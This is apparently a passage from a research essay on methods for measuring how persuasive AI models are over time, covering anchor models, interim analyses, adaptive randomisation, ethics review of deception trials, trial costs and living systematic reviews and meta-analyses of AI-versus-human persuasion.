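Suppose the anchor's effect falls from 8.0 points in January to 6.0 in July, when a new model has an effect of 8.0. Among people recruited in July, the new model is 2 points more persuasive than the anchor, so AI has improved even though people have become harder to persuade. Comparing the new model with the anchor's January result would miss this improvement, because both effects are 8.0 points.

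Two waves aren't enough to establish this reliably. With the group sizes in the protocol, the change in the anchor's effect between two waves has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a fall of 2 points could be due to chance. The trend becomes clearer over several waves. In the *Levers* study, the effect of the shared GPT-4o snapshot barely changed from one experiment to the next, so there was no sign that people became more resistant over the study's five months.

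Even a clear fall could have several causes. The later waves might include more experienced chatbot users, so participants in every wave should answer the same questions about age, politics and use of AI. Some members of an online panel might also join twice and recognise the anchor's arguments. The simplest solution is to let each person take part only once.

The anchor also shows only how people respond to its own style of argument. If the public tires of long lists of facts, an anchor that relies on them will lose its effect, while a new model that argues differently may not. A second anchor with a different style would help detect this, but would require another 1,000 people per wave.

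### Looking at the results early

Researchers are tempted to check the results of a running trial often. If a model has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing after each tenth of the data arrives and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance to about 19%.

RECOVERY's monitoring committee met every two weeks at first, but it planned to recommend stopping early for benefit only if a treatment reduced deaths by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. The committee calculated that with this threshold, even twenty looks at the data would barely affect the false positive rate. At 3.5 standard errors, a treatment with no effect has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of crossing the threshold in either direction at each look, so ten looks add less than half a percentage point to that rate.

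A team running a persuasion platform has little reason to stop early for success, because another thousand short conversations may take only days. A team that stops when a result looks impressive will tend to overestimate the effect. If it then plotted that estimate against capability, the model would appear more persuasive than it is. The protocol therefore fixes the sample size for each model. Early checks should be for harm and technical faults.

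Testing many models increases the chance of false positives. If none of the year's 12 new models differed from the anchor, comparing each with it at the 5% threshold would produce one false difference every 20 months on average. A threshold of 0.4% would keep the chance of any false difference in a year below 5%. Researchers should also publish all 12 estimates, including those that don't meet the threshold.

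### Assigning more people to the better treatment

In response-adaptive assignment, participants' chances of getting each treatment change as results arrive. The chances usually start equal and then shift towards the treatments that seem to work best, so that more participants benefit.

The RECOVERY trial did not adjust its randomisation in response to patients' outcomes, but *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* (Sirkis, Jones and Bowden, 2022) simulated what would have happened if it had. In a version with three drugs and usual care, one adaptive method reduced expected deaths among 9,600 patients from 2,394 to 2,373. It also raised the chance of detecting dexamethasone's benefit from 55% to 60%, because more patients received that drug. The chance of detecting a smaller benefit from lopinavir, which the simulation assumed was real, fell from 10% to 7%.

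These simulations left out drift, which can bias adaptive trials. Suppose two models are equally persuasive and the trial assigns 500 people to each in the first wave. Model A does slightly better by chance, so the trial assigns 800 people to A and 200 to B in the second wave. By then, everyone's opinion has risen by 1.5 points, taking the expected average in both groups from 58.0 to 59.5. Over both waves, A's group would average 58.9 and B's 58.4. A seems half a point more persuasive only because a larger share of its participants joined in the second wave.

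*Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) proposes changing the assignment ratio only between blocks of participants, so researchers can compare people who joined at about the same time. If drift is a serious concern, *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) recommends modelling it, adapting less often and avoiding extreme assignment ratios.

The purpose of adaptive assignment is also doubtful in most persuasion trials. In a trial of deception, assigning more people to the most effective model would mislead more of them, while assigning fewer would leave researchers with the least data on the model they most need to understand. Adaptive assignment makes more sense when persuasion benefits participants, such as when chatbots argue against conspiracy theories.

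In *Continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies* (2013), Mohr and colleagues suggested a way to keep testing health apps while they change. A service offers several apps or versions, monitors how users fare with each, removes those with poorer outcomes and can add new ones at any time. This combines the first evaluation of an app with monitoring after its release.

An AI developer could use the same method to find and withdraw versions that mislead users more often. A research platform should use the method to add new models but not to remove poor performers, because learning how persuasion changes with capability requires good estimates for weak persuaders as well as strong ones. If a model were dropped after a poor start, the estimate of its persuasiveness would be imprecise and probably too low.

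### When a new model may do more harm

An ethics board approves a trial before anyone knows which models will be added to it. *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science* argues that boards should not make researchers keep an evolving technology unchanged after participants consent. That is reasonable for a health app that adds a better menu, but a new model may be much better than earlier ones at making people believe something false.

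The board could approve limits instead of a list of models. The limits could cover the topics on which a model may make false claims, the length of conversations, the use of personal information and the correction that participants receive afterwards. A model that stays within them could join the trial without a new review, but one that remembers earlier conversations or speaks in a realistic voice would need new approval.

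The consent form should explain that the AI systems change over time, that some may argue for false positions, and that participants will learn at the end what was false. Everyone in a wave should see the same form, because a stronger warning could make people harder to persuade. If the form has to change between waves, comparisons within a wave remain fair, but the new wording may change the anchor's effect.

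Debriefing has to undo the model's effect on participants. The corrective conversations that Costello and colleagues used worked against GPT-4o's arguments, but they may not be enough after a conversation with a more persuasive model. The team should therefore measure participants' beliefs again after the correction. It should also deliver the correction with a model or text it has already tested, because the new model might refuse to correct its claims or correct them badly.

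The team could also start each new model with only 200 participants. A stopping rule might pause the arm if their average belief after the correction is more than 2 points higher than before the conversation. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, this rule would have about an 8% chance of pausing a model that leaves no lasting effect, and about a 98% chance of pausing one that leaves a 5-point increase. If a follow-up shows that the correction has worn off, the team should contact participants again.

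*Considerations raised during the regulatory and ethics review of platform clinical trials* found that reviewers wanted researchers to describe early analyses in detail, including what triggers them, what the safety board does and the reasons for the stopping thresholds. But the RECOVERY trial had no fixed thresholds, and its assessors accepted this because it gave the board more flexibility.

An independent committee can also protect a trial from outside pressure to stop too soon. In May 2020, a large observational study linked hydroxychloroquine to a 34% increase in deaths, and Britain's medicines regulator told RECOVERY to stop recruiting to its hydroxychloroquine arm immediately. After the committee reviewed the trial's own data, recruitment continued until the evidence was clear. The journal retracted the study on 5 June.

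A persuasion trial should stop for harm on weaker evidence than RECOVERY required. If RECOVERY's committee had acted too early, patients might have lost an effective drug. When a deception trial stops early, participants lose nothing by not hearing a false claim, and the researchers lose only some precision about one model.

### Cost and pace

Developers launched four frontier models during Active Site's laboratory trial, which shows how hard it is for researchers to keep up with releases. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work, randomly assigning 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks from start to finish, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

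That difference could easily be chance. The AI group's success rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the other group's, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect in either direction. Participants could also switch between current models from three companies, so the trial measured the effect of access to a set of models in mid-2025, not the effect of any one snapshot.

Luca Righetti, one of the study's two senior authors, drew lessons from it in a post for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti doesn't think researchers can run a trial like this for every model release. He proposes trials about every six months, each testing several models, to check whether the faster benchmark tests used in between are accurate. He suggests that if policymakers needed constant evidence, a continuous trial could recruit new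 participants as new models appeared. He thinks the need for skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than the money.

Righetti also points out that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model costs little once a team has recruited its participants. However, splitting the same participants between more models reduces statistical precision. He gives an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. With 6.6% of the internet group succeeding, a trial of Active Site's size would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting that increase. If the team split the AI group between two models, the chance for each would fall to a little over 50%. To test both models properly, the team would have to recruit more people, at an average cost so far of about $12,000 each.

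Persuasion trials are much better suited to continuous recruitment because a conversation takes minutes rather than weeks. According to Righetti, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. A new trial can rarely start and finish in that time, but a platform with an approved protocol could measure the model's immediate effect on opinion before release if the developer provided access.

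Access before release matters most when a release can't be reversed. Righetti limits his six-month proposal to cases where a developer can still act on a late result, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. The proposal doesn't work if the potential harm between trials is intolerable or the wait is too long. It also doesn't work for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall the copies people already have.

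## Keeping a review of the evidence up to date

Even a trial that keeps adding models covers only a few topics and one team's way of prompting. To assess the evidence across trials, researchers do a systematic review, in which they search for every eligible study under rules they wrote in advance. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, an average of the studies' results that gives more weight to the more precise ones.

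A review starts to go out of date as soon as reviewers stop searching for studies. *Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014) reports that in medicine, more than a year commonly passes between the last search and publication. It cites an analysis in which 23% of reviews not updated within two years omitted new evidence that would have substantively changed their conclusions. The paper proposes living systematic reviews, which reviewers keep updating as new studies appear.

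### Starting, updating and stopping

Cochrane (2019), an organisation that produces reviews of health research, sets three conditions for starting a living review. The question must matter to people making decisions, the existing evidence must leave real uncertainty, and new studies must be likely to change the conclusions. AI persuasion meets all three. Good trials of a drug usually give a lasting answer because the drug stays the same, but a new AI model can renew uncertainty about questions that trials had answered well for older models.

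Cochrane's teams search the main databases and trial registries every month. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, the protocol for a living review that began in April 2020, specified weekly searches and a monthly discussion of whether they were still necessary.

If the search finds nothing new, the team changes only the date of the last search, so readers know the conclusions are still current. If it finds studies that are unlikely to change the conclusions, the team tells readers how many are waiting to be included and adds them later. If a study is likely to change the conclusions, the team announces that an update is coming, redoes the analysis and publishes a new version. Teams that expect many studies can publish on a fixed schedule instead, as one of Cochrane's pilot reviews did every four months.

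Nobody has established how large a change in the results should trigger a new version of the review. For AI persuasion, one reasonable trigger would be a new model whose effect falls clearly outside the current version's prediction interval, because readers may be using that interval as a forecast.

Each version has its own date and permanent identifier, so a regulator who relied on the March version can still show in December what it contained. Elliott and colleagues suggest matching peer review to the size of the change, with none for a new search date, an editor's check for a study that barely changes the results, and full but rapid peer review for a changed conclusion.

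The protocol should also state when updating will end. Cochrane stops updating a review when the question no longer matters, the evidence has become reasonably certain, or relevant research is no longer appearing. For AI persuasion, certainty about the models already tested isn't a good reason to stop. A better reason would be that several generations of models in a row had effects close to what the review predicted.

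### A review that found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) examines whether AI persuades people better than humans do. The researchers searched five databases up to 22 May 2025, screened 112 separate records and included seven studies with 17,422 participants, which gave 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

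Hedges' g measures the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. Positive values mean that AI was more persuasive. The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average.

The individual estimates varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues attribute 76% of the variation to real differences between studies. Combined with the sample sizes and the confidence interval, that figure implies a tau of about 0.10 standard deviations. The 95% prediction interval for another similar study is therefore roughly −0.19 to 0.23, so the next study could find a modest advantage for either side without contradicting the average.

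The estimates also measured different things. Most measured opinions or support for a policy, but one measured how often people followed a persuader's advice in a quiz. Two others used people's ratings of how effective a message seemed, which can differ from how much it changed their minds.

### Why seven studies cannot separate three causes

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format (a single message or a conversation) or the subject could each explain the disagreement. None made a significant difference on its own. For example, single messages did 0.05 worse than conversations relative to humans (95% confidence interval from 0.20 worse to 0.10 better).

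When they put all three into one regression, it explained 82% of the variation between studies, and single messages now did 0.49 worse than conversations (0.22 to 0.77 worse). The table, which has one row per study, shows why this result is so fragile.

| Model | Format | Subject | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Message | Health | 2 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Message | Politics | 2 |
| GPT-3 | Message | Propaganda | 1 |
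| GPT-4 | Message | Health | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Quiz | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Politics | 2 |

The analysis grouped the GPT-3 models together, and with that grouping no two studies share the same combination of model, format and subject. The regression estimates six numbers from seven studies, so it would have fitted well almost regardless of what the studies found.

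GPT-4 is the only model tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its messages were about health. The regression predicts 0.22 for the conversations and −0.05 for the messages, a gap of 0.27. Its adjustment for subject comes mainly from GPT-3's messages, which did about 0.22 worse on politics than on health. Adding 0.22 to the prediction for GPT-4's conversations, to estimate how they would have done on health, widens the gap to 0.49. None of the seven studies tested whether the subject matters as much for GPT-4's conversations as for GPT-3's messages.

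The regression also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 by 0.22 (0.02 to 0.42), which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the regression may be overfitted, meaning that it fits chance features of these particular studies. A dozen more studies would not solve the problem if each again changed the model, format and subject at once. A single study that tested one model in both formats on the same subject would help more.

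### From parity to an AI advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues published their comparison with expert persuaders in 2026, a year after that search. A living review would have had to include it, and how much it would change the average depends on choices unrelated to persuasion.

Its results are in points, so pooling them with the older ones requires the standard deviation of people's opinions, assumed here to be 25 points. AI's lead over human persuaders was 6.1 points (about 0.25 standard deviations) in the first experiment, averaged across ordinary people, tournament winners and elite debaters. It was 4.1 points (about 0.16) in the second and 5.9 points (about 0.24) in the third. The calculation leaves out the donation experiment because it measured money.

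| Evidence in the average | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 older estimates | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| With the 2026 study as one estimate | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 | −0.18 to 0.27 |
| With the 2026 study as three estimates | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.14 | −0.17 to 0.32 |

These figures are approximate, but assuming a standard deviation of 20 or 30 points would change the last average only to 0.08 or 0.06. The review still finds no significant difference between AI and humans if the team counts the 2026 study once, but it finds a borderline advantage for AI if the team counts each experiment separately, as Hölbling and colleagues did.

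The prediction interval gets wider even though the review now has much more data, because the new results are so far from most of the old ones. The wider interval is a sign that the studies no longer describe one class of models. The average doesn't show this. It is 0.07 when the newest models lead by about 0.2, so it would badly mislead a campaign deciding whether to replace its canvassers. The average also depends on how many studies tested each generation of models. If someone published ten forgotten experiments with GPT-3, it would fall even though current models hadn't changed.

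Separating the results by model generation is more informative. The comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues report imply averages of about 0.02 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 0.08 for GPT-4 and −0.02 for Claude 3.5 and 3.7, with wide margins of error. The averages did not rise steadily before 2026, but the newest study found a clear lead for AI.

Better models are a likely reason for the shift from parity to an AI advantage, but the newest study also differed in other ways. Its AI systems had fact-based instructions, and much of their lead depended on writing long messages almost instantly. But most of the human persuaders were far more skilled than ordinary volunteers, which should have made AI's lead smaller. The lead also varied by issue, from 3.0 to 9.6 points. The shift is real for text conversations like these, but the two sets of studies can't show how much of it came from the models.

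### What repeated updates do to the error rate

Each time a team updates a review and tests again for a significant difference, it adds another chance of a false positive, as repeated checks of a running trial do. A living review may go on for years without a planned last test, so the risk keeps growing.

*Statistical methods for reliably updating meta-analyses* compared several methods on recently updated Cochrane reviews and in simulations. Standard methods increased the risk of findings that later updates would overturn. The risk was substantial when a review had few trials or widely varying results, and a review of AI persuasion would have both.

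Sequential methods reduce the risk by requiring stronger evidence early on. Cochrane (2017) describes one, trial sequential analysis. The team first calculates how much data a reliable answer would need, allowing for how much results vary between trials. Until the review has that much, the method widens the confidence intervals and raises the threshold for significance. In one common version with four equally spaced analyses, the result must be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero at the first, then 3.0, 2.4 and finally 2.0. The average of 0.07 in the table is about 2.0 standard errors from zero, so it would not be significant at any of the first three analyses.

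A review that corrects for repeated updates needs more trials to reach a firm conclusion. That may be acceptable for a drug, but with AI the true effect may have changed by the time enough trials exist. If a later update overturns a finding, the finding may still have been correct for the models tested at the time. Pooling all model generations and waiting for enough data could delay a warning about the newest one.

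Bayesian updating combines each new result with a prior, a range of values that seemed plausible before the new data. This keeps a striking early study from dominating, but the prior must allow for new models to differ from old ones. Suppose a study of a new model finds a difference of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05. If the review team uses the confidence interval from Hölbling and colleagues as its prior, the combined estimate is only 0.08. That interval describes the average of the old studies, so using it treats the new result as another measurement of that average. If the team uses the wider prediction interval instead, the estimate is 0.17.

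A third option is to report the estimate and its interval at every update without stating whether the result is significant. Elliott and colleagues point out that sequential methods are controversial in meta-analysis because they focus on testing, and that an estimate may be biased if people publicise it only after it passes a test. For AI persuasion, reporting estimates is the better default, since most readers want to know how large the effect is for current models. A sequential rule makes sense if crossing a threshold would trigger a decision, such as restricting a product.

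### What to record about each study

A review can regroup its studies later only if the team recorded the right details at the start.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Two versions of GPT-4o differed by about 3 points |
| Dates of data collection | A phishing experiment from 2024 appeared in a journal in 2026 |
| Capability index | Readers can refit the line as new models arrive |
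| Prompt | One prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect |
| Safeguards, and how often the model complied | GPT-5.2 often argued against theories it was told to promote |
| Control condition, and the skill of any human persuaders | AI led ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6 |
| Outcome | Supplying information changed opinions most but had no advantage for petition signing |
| Time of follow-up | AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months |

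Hölbling and colleagues recorded the model, format, subject, message length, personalisation and outcome, among other things. Their list of variables does not include the prompt, the safeguards, the skill of the human persuaders or the time of follow-up. They published their data and code, so another team could add these fields without starting again. Publishing the table of studies also helps readers catch mistakes. For example, the table lists seven estimates from single messages, but the analysis of format refers to eight.

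### When to retire a study

Cochrane asks review teams to decide in advance whether and how to keep "legacy" information, such as results for a drug that is no longer licensed. A review of AI trials needs such a rule from the start. The rule should depend on which model a study tested, never on what the study found, so that a team can't drop old studies because they made AI look weak.

One simple rule is to include in the main estimate only models released in the past two years. In December 2026, this would leave two of the 12 older estimates, both from the study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Applying the rule requires knowing which snapshot of a model was tested. For example, the 2026 study included a model under the name ChatGPT-4o, which covers versions released before and after the cut-off.

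A model's age is only a rough guide to when a review should retire studies of it, because people keep using some old models, especially those with downloadable weights. A team could instead keep studies of every model that is still widely used, if it can get reliable figures on use. Either way, retired studies should stay in the review's records and in any analysis of how effects change with capability, because measuring that trend requires results from older models.

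### Preprints that change and results that never appear

A review of AI persuasion can't simply leave out preprints, because journal articles take longer to appear and so tend to cover older models. Leaving them out made little difference for Hölbling and colleagues, whose nine peer-reviewed estimates averaged 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15), compared with 0.02 for all 12. But a review limited to journal articles might have no studies of newer models to include.

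But a preprint's content and title can change between versions. The one about conspiracy theories gained an experiment and a new title between January and July 2026. The comparison with expert persuaders was first titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and later *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI's reported advantage over canvassers in raising donations went from "nearly three times" in the first version to more than three times in the second, which also reports a follow-up from September 2026. A review team that identified studies by title could count the same participants twice.

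A title search could miss a study. Hölbling and colleagues searched for titles containing "persuasion", "persuasive", "persuade" or "persuasiveness". A database that matches only whole words would not return a title that uses "out-persuades" instead. The review team should therefore search more broadly. It should also identify each study by its preregistration or dataset and record which version of the paper each number came from. When a new version appears, the team should extract the results again and note what changed.

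Some results are never published. Journals and reporters are more interested in an AI that beats champion debaters than in one that performs about as well as a volunteer. Researchers may also abandon a dull result once the model they tested is out of date.

Hölbling and colleagues checked for missing studies in two ways. Egger's test, which looks for a link between a study's precision and its result, suggested a possible problem (p = 0.018). Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from a lopsided set of results, found none. The researchers conclude that the risk of publication bias is low, and that the Egger's test result probably reflects how few estimates there were and how much they varied. The small number of estimates and their variation also make the trim-and-fill result less reassuring.

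Four eligible papers lacked the statistics needed for the meta-analysis, and Hölbling and colleagues had to exclude all four even after writing to their authors. Searching registries for planned trials and asking what became of them would help a living review find unpublished results.

### Planning the pooling before the trials

In a prospective meta-analysis, researchers choose the trials and the method of combining them before anyone knows the results. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, explain that knowing the results can bias almost every decision in an ordinary review, such as which trials to include, which outcome to emphasise and when to do the analysis. For example, anyone who now chooses a cut-off date for "modern" AI models already knows that the 2026 study favoured AI.

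Planning ahead also lets the teams make their trials comparable. Suppose four teams choose their own subjects but agree to test the same two model snapshots in both conversations and single messages. Each team can then compare the formats with the model and subject held constant, and the meta-analysis can average the four comparisons. Those four trials would be more informative about format than the seven in the existing review, none of which compared the formats directly.

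In a prospective meta-analysis, teams run and publish their own trials, but they have to agree on outcomes, data sharing and what to do if early results show harm. In one such meta-analysis of oxygen levels for premature babies, the teams made different decisions about sharing interim data, and some trials stopped early while others continued. Teams studying deception would need to agree on when to share interim data and when to stop before their trials began.

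Organising such a group takes time, and the models may be obsolete before the teams finish negotiating. The agreement should therefore fix the measurements, a rule for choosing models, and one anchor model that every team tests. Trials whose results are already known can be included through a nested design, in which the teams combine old and new evidence but also report the new trials separately. This design would suit research on AI persuasion, where it is too late to plan everything in advance.

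The most ambitious version, ALL-IN, combines prospective and living reviews. Trials send in participants' data continuously, and the team uses a statistical measure called an e-value to check the combined result at any time without raising the false positive rate. ALL-IN can require more participants and complex data sharing, and Seidler and colleagues know of only one full use so far, in six trials of vaccination among healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

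### Living reviews of AI in 2026

No living review of AI persuasion trials seems to exist yet. The nearest equivalent is a living map of research on language models in health and social care. According to the EPPI Centre's *About this map* (2026), version 11 came out on 30 June 2026, and a new version had appeared about every two months over the previous year. The main map covers 996 reports, 54 of them new in that version. It sorts studies by features such as the model and the task, which can show where trials are missing, but it does not pool their results to estimate how large an effect is.

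The map's team uses AI to help classify the reports, but it stopped recording each study's type of service because the AI tools could not classify this reliably. For the same reason, a persuasion review that used AI to extract snapshots and prompts would need to check a sample by hand.

Researchers have set up living reviews quickly when there was demand. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, counted 97 on COVID-19 alone by November 2022. For AI persuasion, the amount of reading should not be an obstacle. Hölbling and colleagues screened 112 records covering almost two and a half years, or about four a month, and a small team could manage even ten times as many. Keeping the team together may be harder. When Cochrane evaluated its pilot reviews, it found some people who had written earlier versions were no longer available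 to work on the updates.
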